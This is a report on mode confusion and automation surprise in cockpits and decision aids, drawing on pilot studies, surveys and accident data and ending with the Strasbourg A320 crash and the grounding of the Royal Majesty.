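# Mode confusion and automation surprise in safety-critical decision aids

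## What are mode confusion and automation surprise?

Mode confusion is a mismatch between the state or behaviour a person attributes to an automated system and its actual state or behaviour. An automation surprise occurs when the system does something its user did not expect, or fails to do something the user expected. Researchers developed both ideas mainly by studying airline cockpits, where computers had taken over much of the flying, but the same problems occur in cars, operating theatres and living rooms, and can arise even with software that only gives advice. Both ideas depend on the concept of a *mode*, a system state that determines the meaning or effect of an input or display.

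*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes a "universal" remote that works a television, a stereo, a video recorder and a cable box, with a button to select each one. A viewer presses the recorder's button and starts a film. The phone rings and the viewer presses "mute", but nothing happens, because muting is a television command and the remote is still set to the recorder. The buttons do not stay down and the remote has no display, so the viewer has to remember which device they last selected. Pressing "mute" here was a *mode error*, an action that would be right in the mode the person believes is active but is wrong in the mode that is active.

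Pilots can make the same error with a descent. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, discuss an airliner in which the same display shows a target vertical speed in one mode and a target flight-path angle in the other. Though hard to confuse when spoken, a vertical speed of 2,500 feet per minute and an angle of 2.5 degrees look almost alike on that display. The pilot has to check a separate mode indication to know which is in force. At 140 knots, a plausible approach speed, a 2.5-degree descent is roughly 620 feet per minute, about a quarter of 2,500.

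### From text editors to cockpits

The name "mode error" comes from early text editors, which had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. The psychologist Donald Norman included the error in a theory of slips, actions that do not come out as the person intended, while classifying roughly 1,000 of them. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) describes an experimental editor in which typing the word "edit" while in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and then the means of undoing the damage. The typist in such a case has a sensible intention and carries it out properly, but has misclassified the situation. Norman also mentions autopilots and digital watches, whose buttons and displays change meaning with the mode, and notes that a person who gets the mode wrong may misread the display as well as take the wrong action.

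*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, argues that a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the system's configuration and a system that interprets the same input differently in different configurations. The user's carelessness alone therefore cannot explain the error.

Unlike a text editor, the automation in an airliner can act without waiting for its user. In the late 1980s, Earl Wiener of the University of Miami followed crews at two American airlines for three years as they flew the Boeing 757. In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener (1989) found that pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how its automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage the flight. He liked to sum up the confusion in the three questions he said pilots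 asked most often about the automation: what it was doing, why, and what it would do next. Sarter and Woods repeat these questions and add a fourth: "how in the world did we get into that mode?"

That fourth question points to why the older concept was too narrow. Norman's editors changed state only when somebody typed something, so a mode error always came from something the user did. The flight management system, which can fly an airliner along a programmed route from takeoff to landing, also changes mode when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude, or to keep the pilot from putting the aircraft into an unsafe configuration. A pilot can therefore make an error by failing to step in when needed. Sarter and Woods shifted attention from the erroneous act to *mode awareness*, or knowing the automation's current state and what it will do next. *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That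 Mode?*, the journal version of their argument, explains that flexibility requires extra knowledge and monitoring, because each added way of doing a task is one more thing to keep track of.

Sarter and Woods use the 1990 crash at Bangalore as their worked example. On their account, the pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had entered before. That close to the target, the automation was already in an altitude-acquisition phase, during which selecting a lower altitude activates a mode called "open descent". The engines went to idle, and the automation held the selected speed by adjusting the aircraft's pitch. Without power, this required an excessive rate of descent. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know he was inside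 the 200-foot band and so had no reason to watch the mode display for a change.

These cases are dangerous because time passes before the crew discovers its mistaken belief. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, describe the usual course. The crew's understanding of what the automation is doing becomes wrong, perhaps because of an incorrect entry or a mode change that nobody asked for. For a while nothing looks odd. Then the aircraft flies past the point where it should have begun its descent, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. Crews generally noticed the problem from the aircraft's movement, seldom from the displays of the automation's state, and by then they might have little time left.

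A driver can have the same experience. Degani once set his cruise control at 40 miles an hour on a wet night. When the traffic sped up, he overrode it with the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles. Nothing on the dashboard showed that the cruise control was still engaged, and he forgot about it. This mode confusion lasted for miles. On the exit ramp he lifted his foot, expecting to coast, but just below 40 the cruise control took over again. The automation surprise lasted about a second, as the car shot into an intersection that was luckily empty.

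Writers do not always keep these terms apart. Andre and Degani call "automation surprises" an ill-defined phrase, and *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, by Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, treats lack of mode awareness, mode confusion and automation surprise as names for one class of problem. The distinction is useful in practice because testers can observe a surprise only once it happens, but can look for confusion beforehand by asking people what the system is doing and what it will do next.

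Defining confusion by what one person believes takes a side in a dispute. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, distinguishes an account of surprise based on individual cognition from one based on sensemaking spread across people and machines. Our definition leans towards the individual account, which makes confusion easier to measure but fits less well when, for example, each of two pilots knows half of what is going on.

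### When the output is only advice

A *decision aid* is a system that gives a person an alert, a ranking, a classification or a recommendation and leaves the action to that person. An autopilot moves the aircraft, whereas a decision aid produces only indications, such as a message on a screen or a tone. Mode confusion can still arise, even though nothing happens until a person acts. Norman's remark about displays applies here directly, and Sarter and Woods likewise place mode errors in machines where "the same actions and indications mean different things in different modes".

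When a system only gives advice, its users can also lose the usual way of discovering their confusion. The crews Woods and Sarter studied discovered theirs because the aircraft did something they had not intended. A doctor who misreads a recommendation and follows it sees only the action she intended. Any harm may appear hours later and look like an effect of the patient's illness. So a decision aid may cause as much confusion as an autopilot but fewer surprises, and an incident log with few entries is weak evidence that people understand the aid.

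There is some reason to think the cockpit findings also apply to medicine. Wiener had studied pilots, but in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* he expected that the findings probably applied equally to medicine. Woods and Sarter report the same patterns in studies of physicians using computer-based systems in critical care.

A hypothetical hospital calculator for the starting dose of an antibiotic shows what a doctor can misread. The doctor enters the patient's weight and the result of a blood test of kidney function, and the calculator displays a figure in milligrams. If the figure is above a fixed ceiling, a red warning appears beside it. A switch sets whether the figure is per dose or per day. The user guide states that the maker validated the calculator only for adults.

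The switch gives the calculator two ordinary modes. If a doctor mistakes a daily total of 900 milligrams for a single dose and orders it three times a day, she gives three times the intended amount. Even with the switch set correctly, she can be wrong about the calculator's *advisory scope*, which is the set of tasks, conditions and decisions its advice is meant for. The line about adults is a *scope restriction*, a stated limit on that scope. Her *user model* is what she believes about how the calculator behaves, and it can be wrong in at least four ways.

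A clinician can misunderstand what a dose calculator's advice is for. Suppose the calculator recommends a starting dose. On the fourth day of treatment, with the drug already in the patient's blood, she reopens it to decide whether to change the dose. She enters the data accurately and the arithmetic is correct, but the result is still a dose for a patient who is just starting treatment.

The advice is also valid only under certain conditions. Suppose the patient is a twelve-year-old who weighs 41 kilograms. The formula needs only a weight and a blood result, so it still produces a dose, as precise as any other. This child is an *out-of-scope case*, meaning one where staff should not rely on the advice because of the restriction. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) gives a related example from hospital monitoring. Marathon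 runners can have resting heart rates below many hospitals' alarm thresholds, so the alarm goes off constantly for a healthy patient. Staff can at least hear that the threshold doesn't suit the runner, whereas the child's dose looks entirely normal.

People can also disagree about whether the calculator advises or decides. A nurse may mistake a figure in the patient's record for a prescription when it is a proposal that no doctor has reviewed. Conversely, a doctor may treat the figure as a draft to correct after the ward round, unaware that the hospital has connected the calculator to the infusion pump and that it is no longer only a decision aid. This kind of misreading is the closest to mode confusion in the cockpit. In Sarter and Woods's simulator study, some pilots entered a new target without activating a mode to pursue it, and were surprised when the aircraft did not respond.

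Finally, the doctor can misread the absence of a warning. When no red warning appears, she concludes that the dose is safe, but the missing warning shows only that the dose is below a limit set for adults. That limit is wrong for the twelve-year-old. It is irrelevant for an adult who is allergic to the antibiotic, because the calculator has no information about allergies. The screen looks the same whether the software has run the check she has in mind, a different check, or none.

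### Where a scope limit differs from a mode

Calling all of these "mode confusion" stretches the term. Norman, Wiener, and Sarter and Woods wrote about the states of machines. This report extends the term to advisory scope, and their findings should not be taken as evidence for that extension. The case for it is that in both problems, one output has different implications depending on a condition the user has to keep in mind, although the analogy is weak in several places.

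A mode usually has an indicator, even if a poor one, and designers can mark its beginning and end with a light or a sound. A scope limit may be indicated only in a user guide. The calculator works the same way for a twelve-year-old patient as for a forty-year-old, and it cannot detect the difference unless somebody enters an age. Advice to "watch for mode changes" is useless here because the calculator stays in the same mode.

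A mode error also differs from out-of-scope use in that the action is definitely wrong for the active mode, as determined by the system's design. Advice used outside its scope is unsupported, but it may still be right. The calculator's figure for the twelve-year-old might be adequate. A doctor who uses the calculator on ten children without mishap may conclude that the restriction is a formality, whereas a viewer who presses "mute" in the wrong mode discovers the mistake at once. The limits of a scope can also be unclear. Engineers can list an autopilot's modes, but whether "adults only" includes a seventeen-year-old who weighs 90 kilograms depends on what the maker tested and how the restriction defines an adult.

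Designers can address part of this. If a calculator asks for an age and blocks the figure for anyone under eighteen, the scope restriction works much like a mode, with an indicator and a boundary. Without such a check, the restriction appears only in the documentation, and only people who have read it know the limit exists.

### Automation bias and plain failure

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to take the absence of a warning as reassurance, without enough checking. To an observer, it can look the same as mode confusion. Suppose two doctors each give the twelve-year-old the calculator's dose. One wrongly believes that the calculator covers children, which is mode confusion. The other knows that it does not, but she is busy and the figure looks reasonable, so she accepts it, which is automation bias.

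A doctor can be confused about what a calculator is doing without being biased toward trusting it. She might redo its arithmetic by hand every time, using the same adult formula, and never learn that the formula is wrong for the patient. The two problems also combine, most easily when the calculator gives no warning. A doctor who wrongly thinks that it screens for allergies has what seems to her a good reason not to check the chart.

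The two doctors need different remedies. A clearer statement of the calculator's limit may help the first but would probably not help the second much, since she could already recite it. Asking each doctor, before she knows the outcome, which patients the calculator is for can help tell them apart, but a correct answer does not prove that she had the limit in mind at the bedside. Sarter and Woods found pilots who could describe the automation correctly in a debriefing but had failed to apply that knowledge in flight, which they call inert knowledge.

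Plain system failure is also distinct from mode confusion. Suppose that a programming fault makes the calculator double the dose for every patient over 100 kilograms. A doctor who follows the figure understands what the calculator is for and how it should work, and the remedy is to fix the software. Read literally, the definition of mode confusion would cover this case, because the doctor believes the calculator behaves in a way it does not. The term is more useful if it applies only when the system is working as its designers intended. Most of the cockpit cases meet that condition. Wiener found that the equipment worked "as advertised" and still made new and more serious kinds of error possible, and Woods and Sarter heard designers answer evidence of trouble by pointing out that the system had "performed as designed".

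Automation surprise is a broader category than mode confusion because equipment failures can also cause it. Mauro and colleagues studied pilots' explanations of automation that was working properly, but they list undetected failures in sensors and other systems among the causes of surprise. An investigator who knows only that a crew or doctor was surprised does not yet know whether to examine the equipment or the user's beliefs about it.

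## How often do trained pilots misjudge their automation?

Most airline pilots who answer surveys agree that their automation still surprises them. Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. Of the 135 (15%) who replied, about two-thirds agreed that the automation still did surprising things, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. With so few replies, pilots with complaints may be overrepresented. Because agreement with a general statement reveals little about what goes wrong, Sarter and Woods also asked for specific incidents.

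One crew had programmed a descent and then watched the aircraft fly past the point where it should have started down. Air traffic control had earlier levelled them off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and they had not corrected the cruise altitude in the flight management computer. By the time they worked this out, the airspeed had dropped from 280 knots to 190. When they started the descent themselves, the computer commanded a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

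Thirty-eight reports were about how the computer plans and flies a descent. Another 28 described mode changes that no pilot had commanded, and six came from pilots who could not get out of the automatic approach mode when they had to. Sarter also watched ten crews training on the 737-300 and saw many of the same difficulties. The two researchers then designed a simulated flight to provoke these difficulties.

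### Twenty pilots and one simulated flight

Twenty airline pilots volunteered. Fourteen already flew the 737-300 and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, while the other six were about to finish their training on the aircraft. Each flew a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a trainer with a working cockpit but no motion. An instructor in the other seat played both the second pilot and air traffic control. An observer sat behind them, introduced failures, and recorded what the pilot did on a sheet prepared in advance, which laid out the ways the flight could unfold.

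Sarter and Woods built a series of probes into this flight, each an event or question meant to expose a particular gap in a pilot's knowledge or mode awareness. Some probes required action. For example, the "controller" might turn the aircraft off its route, and the pilot then had to get the automation to rejoin it. Others were questions asked at quiet moments, such as "What would you do if this failed?" or "What will the display show next?" The researchers asked these during the flight because they wanted to know whether pilots could use their knowledge as well as recite it. Conditions were otherwise easy, with no weather problems and an instructor who told the pilots not to hurry.

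The pilots handled routine tasks well. Fewer than six of the 20 had any trouble changing the route, building a holding pattern, setting up an instrument approach or entering altitude restrictions along the way. On seven other tasks, more than 14 did not perform adequately.

### The aborted takeoff

Just before takeoff, each pilot had to say how they would stop if they abandoned the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The autothrottle moves the thrust levers automatically, and on this aircraft its behaviour changes partway down the runway.

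The pilot first pushes the levers partway forward and presses a button. The autothrottle then advances them to takeoff thrust, while the mode display shows "N1", the engine speed used as the thrust target. The autothrottle keeps moving the levers towards that target until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, when it stops moving them and the display changes to "THR HOLD", for throttle hold. From then on, the levers stay where the pilot puts them.

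If a pilot pulls the throttles back to stop at 40 knots, the autothrottle will advance them again and add thrust unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left that step out. They described pulling the throttles back, applying reverse thrust and braking by hand. Above 64 knots, the autothrottle would not have interfered with any of this. Their answer closely fits the definition of a mode error because it suits a mode that was not yet active.

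The researchers then asked directly about disconnecting the autothrottle. Three of the 16 realised they had missed this step. Two others were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand, just in case. Sarter and Woods doubted this would work in practice, since a pilot who does not expect the levers to move has no reason to hold them. One of the four who gave the right answer thought disconnecting was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen if the autothrottle stayed connected.

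The researchers counted 13 pilots who did not understand how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff. Three more understood it but failed to apply what they knew (the inert knowledge described earlier), so a written exam would have identified only the first 13.

Sixteen out of 20 is striking, but it is easy to read too much into it. None of the pilots actually aborted a takeoff. Some might do by habit what they leave out of a spoken list, and others might do worse with only seconds to act. The group was also small. Even if the 20 volunteers had been a random sample of 737-300 pilots, the result would be compatible with a true share from about 58% to 92%. The researchers had also picked situations where they expected trouble. The 80% is an estimate of how many pilots had this particular gap, not of how often pilots misjudge the autothrottle at work, where they rarely have to abandon a takeoff.

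### Predicting the display and leaving the approach

The researchers also asked the pilots what the mode display would show during the takeoff. Five of the 20 expected both N1 and THR HOLD, 12 mentioned only one, and three could not predict any indication. Only one pilot could give the whole sequence.

Results were similar for the go-around mode, which a pilot uses to climb away from an abandoned landing. It becomes available once the aircraft descends below 2,000 feet. Five pilots knew this. Eight knew that it depended on altitude but could not remember the figure, three wrongly thought it depended on another event, and four had no idea.

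The 2,000-foot figure is arguably trivia, because a pilot who knows that the mode engages at some point during the descent can look for it on the display. The throttle indications matter more, because they mark when the levers start responding to the pilot's inputs. Predicting indications also helps with monitoring, since a pilot who expects a particular indication can notice when it fails to appear.

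A more practical test was whether pilots knew how to leave the approach mode. In an instrument landing, the aircraft follows two radio beams: the localizer, which lines it up with the runway, and the glideslope, which sets its angle of descent. Once the automation has captured both, selecting another mode in the usual way has no effect. Sarter and Woods asked the pilots what they would do if a controller then told them to change heading and altitude because of other traffic. Pilots can leave the mode in three ways: pressing the go-around buttons on the throttles, switching off the autopilot and both flight directors (which display steering guidance), or retuning the navigation radio.

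Of the 20 pilots, three knew all three methods, three knew two, and seven knew none. The other seven named at least one method that would work and at least one that would not. Six pilots thought they could press the approach button again, which does nothing, and five expected a different vertical mode to take over. A pilot who has to avoid another aircraft may not have time to try a method that fails.

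Sarter and Woods report in their results that seven pilots suggested an ineffective method, but in their discussion they put the number at 14. They do not explain the difference, though the counts would agree if the pilots who knew no working method had also guessed wrongly. On either count, only six pilots named two or more working methods and no ineffective ones.

The researchers cut off the glideslope signal late in the approach, at about 3,000 feet. The glideslope pointer and guidance bars vanished from the main display, but no alarm appeared there, and the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. At an ordinary rate of descent, an aircraft at 3,000 feet reaches the ground in about four minutes. Afterwards, 54% could say what the loss of the signal meant. That percentage cannot come from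 20 people but fits seven out of 13, so probably not everyone answered.

### Does experience help?

Experienced pilots report fewer gaps in their understanding of the automation. In the 737-300 questionnaire, 67% of pilots with at least 1,200 hours on the aircraft disagreed that it had modes they did not understand, compared with 28% of those with fewer hours.

The simulator results are less reassuring, because Sarter and Woods found major differences between the experienced pilots and the trainees on only three tasks. Experience did seem to reduce the error of entering a target without activating a mode. Five of the six trainees made it at least once, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But five of the experienced pilots and three of the trainees selected the approach mode without first lowering the altitude setting, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

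One comment in the debriefing was "I never knew that I did not know this." The researchers suspected that pilots were overconfident because they could get by on a few familiar methods and seldom encountered the parts of the system they had misunderstood. That would explain why reported gaps shrink with experience, even though many experienced pilots still failed the unusual tasks. The questionnaire may also be accurate within limits, since a pilot who sticks to familiar methods will meet fewer surprises until a controller asks for something those methods cannot do.

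Mauro and colleagues gave a larger group of pilots a questionnaire that asked them to explain several automation surprises, and received 178 usable responses. In one event, an aircraft turned sharply to join the localizer beam and flew straight through it, as it might have done with a human at the controls. Of the pilots who answered that question, 83% gave only acceptable explanations. In another event, the pilot set a new, lower altitude just as the automation was starting to level off, and the aircraft kept climbing. Only 49% of those who answered gave only acceptable explanations for this. The share was 21% for a programmed descent that missed its altitude restrictions.

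These pilots were not flying while they answered, so workload cannot explain their poor answers. Neither flight hours, nor years of flying, nor the source of their automation training predicted how well they did. Only eight rated their knowledge of automation as small or very small. Explaining a surprise is harder than recovering from one, and a pilot may know which button to press without being able to say why it works. Still, the results make it hard to argue that experience alone will fill the gaps in pilots' knowledge.

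### Newer aircraft and missed mode changes

Sarter and Woods also found mode errors and automation surprises on the Airbus A320, whose automation has more authority than that of the earlier 737-300 and does more without instructions from the pilots. They collected surprises from pilots who flew the A320, then observed pilots in a full-mission simulation, which reproduces a whole flight with its normal duties. The kind of mistake seemed to change, with more opportunities for pilots to step in late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. The researchers thought the aircraft's greater autonomy and the closer links between its systems might be responsible.

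Pilots can step in to correct an automation error only if they notice it. Johnson and Pritchett (2007), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, tested whether pilots would detect an error in autopilot mode selection, the kind of mistake at issue in the 1992 Airbus crash near Strasbourg. Working airline crews flew landing approaches in a simulator, commanding the mode that holds a chosen flight-path angle. They monitored the approach on the ordinary instruments and on a head-up display, which shows flight information in the pilot's view through the windscreen. This design tests detection separately from knowledge, since a pilot who can explain both descent modes may still not notice which one is active.

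*Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008), a magazine article, describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which the experimenters triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Although the display announced each change in the normal way, 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path. The article does not name the experimenters and takes the figure from a website that tracks automation problems, so the result deserves less weight than the 737-300 results.

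Rosenkrans also quotes Boeing researchers who found that pilots miss 30% to 40% of the changes on the mode display, even though a green box briefly appears around each change to draw the eye. A pilot can miss a change without being confused about the mode. For example, a pilot who correctly expects the aircraft to level off at 10,000 feet may not bother to read the label that confirms it. The percentage does not separate these misses from the ones that matter, where the aircraft has done something the pilot did not expect.

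### What pilots report from everyday flying

Finding out how often automation surprises pilots in service requires asking them about ordinary flights. De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, analysed questionnaires from 200 Dutch airline pilots recruited through the pilots' union, through websites and at pre-flight briefings. The questionnaire asked about the last time the pilot had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" One respondent recalled programming a new approach while already flying one, and seeing the aircraft start to turn back towards the beginning.

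The survey estimated about three automation surprises per pilot per year. Half the respondents flew 28 or more flights a month, so a typical pilot would have roughly one surprise per hundred flights. About 90% of the surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong height or speed, and only one led to damage. Based on the other 10%, a pilot could expect a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years. De Boer and Hurts likewise concluded in *Automation surprise*, the first account of the survey, that surprises are widespread but rarely have serious consequences.

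Those figures are probably the best available guide to how often pilots notice a surprise. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that the figures depend on memory and that pilots with a good story to tell may have been more willing to take part. Even with better recruiting, pilots could only report surprises that somebody had discovered. In this survey, 89% said they had noticed the latest one themselves, but confusion that never came to light could not appear in the answers. The pilots who would have mishandled an aborted takeoff would have had nothing to report, because most of them had never faced one.

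The survey is also a poor guide to how many surprises came from mode confusion. Asked what had caused the latest one, 63% of the pilots chose "system malfunction", sometimes along with other causes. De Boer and Dekker interpret this as misunderstanding on the pilots' part, on the grounds that certified aircraft systems seldom fail. They may be right about most cases. But a pilot who ticks "malfunction" could be describing a faulty sensor, a badly designed function or a sound function that the pilot misread, and the answers do not show which. If many of the malfunctions were real, mode confusion would account for a smaller part of the three surprises a year. (The authors go on to use the same answers to choose between rival explanations of surprise, a dispute taken up later.)

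A second estimate comes from a survey of 145 airline pilots, attributed to Joris Field, which found an average of two mode confusion events per pilot per year. Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise*, a news article, summarises the survey and reports that the automation's vertical navigation was the largest source of these events. Two confusions and three surprises a year look consistent, since confusion is only one cause of surprise. However, this agreement is weak evidence because the article does not explain how Field chose the pilots or defined an event.

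Voluntary incident reports give more detail than surveys, and Rosenkrans retells several from 2007. On a DC-9 cruising at 34,000 feet, the first officer cleaned the autopilot's control panel with a wet wipe and accidentally switched the autopilot from altitude hold to climb. Light turbulence hid the slow climb until an alert sounded 250 feet higher. On a Boeing 737-700, turbulence from another aircraft's wake apparently caused the automation to drop the mode that was holding its turn to an assigned heading. Neither pilot noticed the new mode, and the aircraft was about 70 degrees off course when the controller corrected them. Controllers do sometimes discover such problems, as this one did, although no pilot in the Dutch survey credited air traffic control with discovering their latest automation surprise.

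Such reports are good evidence that a particular failure can happen and of how it looked from the cockpit. They do not establish how often it happens, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported.

### What accident figures can show

The most authoritative accident figures come from the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). The working group, which included regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers, Sarter and Woods among them, reviewed 26 accidents and 20 major incidents from around the world, along with 734 voluntary incident reports from the United States. It concluded that "autoflight mode confusion errors continue to occur", despite better displays and training since an earlier FAA report in 1996. Mode selection errors were a factor in seven of the 26 accidents (27%).

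The 27% figure is the share of accidents that involved a wrong mode selection. It does not show how often pilots select the wrong mode across all flights, or that the error caused those accidents. Judging how dangerous wrong selections are also requires knowing how often crews make them and land safely, which a collection of accidents cannot show. If crews select the wrong mode on 1% of flights, finding the error in 27% of accidents suggests a serious hazard. If they do so on 27% of flights, the error is as common on accident flights as on any others.

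The second conclusion fails because the group selected its 26 accidents for their relevance to how crews use automation to manage the flight path. The share among all airline accidents could be much lower. An error present in an accident did not necessarily cause it, either. The group warned that its percentages do not represent how often anything happens across all accidents or incidents.

Even the 26 are uncertain, because accident investigators can often recover which mode was active but usually cannot establish with much confidence what the crew intended or believed, especially when the pilots have died. An entry for "mode selection error" may therefore cover a slip of the hand, a misunderstanding of the mode or a deliberate choice that turned out badly, and only some of these are mode confusion. Investigators may also miss confusion that left no trace in the controls. Incident reporters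 can describe what they were thinking, but they write from memory and choose which events to report, so neither kind of record can simply be used to correct the other.

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group also cites evidence from routine flying, a 2011 Boeing survey of airline pilots worldwide. In the survey, 61% said they had repeatedly had difficulty completing tasks with the flight management system during their first six months on their current aircraft, and only 25% said their training had prepared them adequately. Although they were already qualified, 62% needed between three and twelve months of flying passengers or cargo to become comfortable with the system. The survey measured difficulty and comfort, not how often pilots were mistaken about a mode, but it suggests that pilots still have a good deal to learn after passing their final check.

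The evidence closest to a proper sample comes from the Line Operations Safety Audit, a programme in which trained observers sit in the cockpit on normal flights and record what crews do, whether or not anything goes wrong. The group drew on audits of 9,155 flights, and on more than 2,200 written accounts in which the observer rated the crew's use of automation as poor to marginal or outstanding. Pilots' handling of modes contributed to more than 40% of the poor and marginal ratings given for climbs and for descents and landings. This too is a share of flights that had already stood out, so it does not show what share of all crews struggle with modes. Crews may also be more careful when an observer is watching.

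The same accounts suggest that being able to predict a display matters in practice. Some crews read out and cross-checked the active modes, as procedure required, but still became confused about what the aircraft would do. The crews who avoided confusion did so mainly by anticipating what a mode would do and briefing each other beforehand, in more depth than procedure required. Sarter and Woods had tested much the same ability by asking pilots what the display would show next, and most had struggled to answer.

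## How has misread advice led to accidents?

Four well-documented accidents each involved a different kind of misreading. Near Strasbourg in 1992, an airliner's crew probably set up a descent in the wrong mode. In 1995, the officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty navigated for more than a day by a position that no longer came from satellites. Over Überlingen in 2002, a crew heard their collision-avoidance system's instruction to climb but followed a controller who had told them to descend. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, the stall warning went silent at very low speeds, where its silence did not mean that the stall had ended. Only the last two accidents involved decision aids in the strict sense, since an autopilot was steering in the first two.

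Investigators knew the outcome of each accident, which makes the signal that mattered easy to identify afterwards. A misreading almost certainly led to the Royal Majesty accident, but it is only the most likely of several explanations for the one at Strasbourg.

### Strasbourg, 1992: one window for two kinds of descent

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 from Lyon was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. The approach called for a 3.3-degree descent, or about 850 feet a minute at 145 knots. The aircraft instead descended at about 3,300 feet a minute and hit a wooded ridge near Mont Sainte-Odile roughly a minute later. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died.

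The main clue is that the two numbers share the same digits. The A320 had the kind of shared display that Sarter and Woods described, with one knob and one small window for both descent modes and a push-button to switch between them. The window left off the last two zeros of a vertical speed, so 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33", while an angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3". A pilot who thought the angle mode was active would turn the knob until the expected digits appeared. Only the missing decimal point and the mode labels would show the mistake.

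The French commission of inquiry considered a confusion of this kind among the most likely explanations, but could not prove it. The crew might have forgotten to change modes, tried to change and failed, or accidentally dialled in the wrong number. The commission thought a fault in the control panel was less likely but did not rule it out. Such a fault would have been a system failure rather than a confusion, and it could have produced the same descent.

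Whatever had set the descent rate, the commission was surer that neither pilot noticed it was about four times too high, although the vertical speed indicator, the nose-down attitude and the rising airspeed all indicated it. The crew had switched late from the approach they had planned and were busy lining the aircraft up with the runway. Both were new to the A320, with 162 and 61 hours on it, and the commission criticised how little they checked each other's actions. The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft gets dangerously close to terrain, and French rules did not yet require one.

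Airbus later changed the window to show vertical speed with all four digits, as "-3300", so that it no longer resembles the other mode's reading. The two modes still share a knob, so a pilot who does not look at the window can still make the mistake. The French authorities also made ground proximity warnings compulsory. These warnings work even when the crew has not noticed which mode is active.

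### Royal Majesty, 1995: a position without satellites

The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The following night it ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost business cost about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces in detail how such a large error went unnoticed.

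The ship's autopilot followed a programmed track using positions from a GPS receiver. According to a letter the NTSB (1997) sent with its recommendations, the receiver's antenna cable separated enough about 52 minutes after departure that the receiver switched to dead reckoning. In this mode, it estimated the ship's position from an earlier position, speed and heading, without allowing for wind or current. Wind and sea then pushed the ship west-south-west for more than 33 hours. An error of 17 miles over that time is an average drift of only about half a knot.

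The receiver signaled the change with a one-second series of chirps, like those of a wristwatch alarm. For as long as the problem lasted, its small screen showed "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", meaning that no satellite position was available. The screen still showed latitude and longitude in the usual format. The receiver also had a connection for an external alarm, but nobody had attached one.

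The autopilot did not detect the receiver's change to dead reckoning because the two manufacturers had made different assumptions. Raytheon designed the receiver to mark its data as invalid with a status code. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to read that code. Its designers assumed that a device identifying itself as a GPS receiver would send only satellite positions, and would leave fields blank or stop transmitting if it had none. The company had heard during the ship's construction that the backup would be Loran-C, a land-based radio navigation system, and nobody had mentioned dead reckoning. In another letter, the NTSB (1997) concluded that the receiver's output should have identified which mode it was in.

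The autopilot had a safeguard against bad positions. It kept its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if the receiver's position differed from it by more than 200 metres. This check was useful only while the receiver was using satellites. Once the receiver was also estimating position from the ship's speed and heading, neither estimate accounted for the ship's sideways drift, so the two continued to match and the alarm did not sound.

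All the watch officers testified that they had not seen "SOL" or "DR" on the screen during the voyage, although they knew what both meant. They had seen both indications before, during brief losses of satellite signal that they called "chopping". During chopping, the map on the radar screen jumped about, the position alarm usually sounded, and the trouble generally passed within minutes. Officers used to this may well have expected any loss of satellite signal to be obvious, but this time the map stayed steady and showed the ship on its track.

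The crew's other checks did not correct their belief about the ship's position. At about 18:45 on the second day, the chief officer saw a radar target close to where he expected the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming by eye that it was the buoy. The target was probably another buoy, about 15 miles away, that marks the edge of the shoals. He testified that he had compared the GPS position with Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to accept, because at a steady drift the ship would have been about 14 miles off by 17:00, and the Loran-C showed the correct position after the grounding.

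Later that evening, the lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and finally blue and white water straight ahead. The second officer acknowledged these reports but did nothing about them. He also told the master twice that he had seen the next buoy, when he had not. He explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", so he was relying on the GPS to confirm the ship had reached the buoy, when he should have used a sighting of the buoy to check the GPS.

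An automatic log at the back of the bridge recorded evidence of the fault. It took its course and speed from the GPS. For most of the voyage it printed courses of 197 and 000 degrees while the ship was steering about 336. Its regular speed entries stayed at 12.7 knots even while the ship sat on the shoal. The log dates the first loss of satellites to within minutes, which is one reason the mechanical part of the investigation is convincing.

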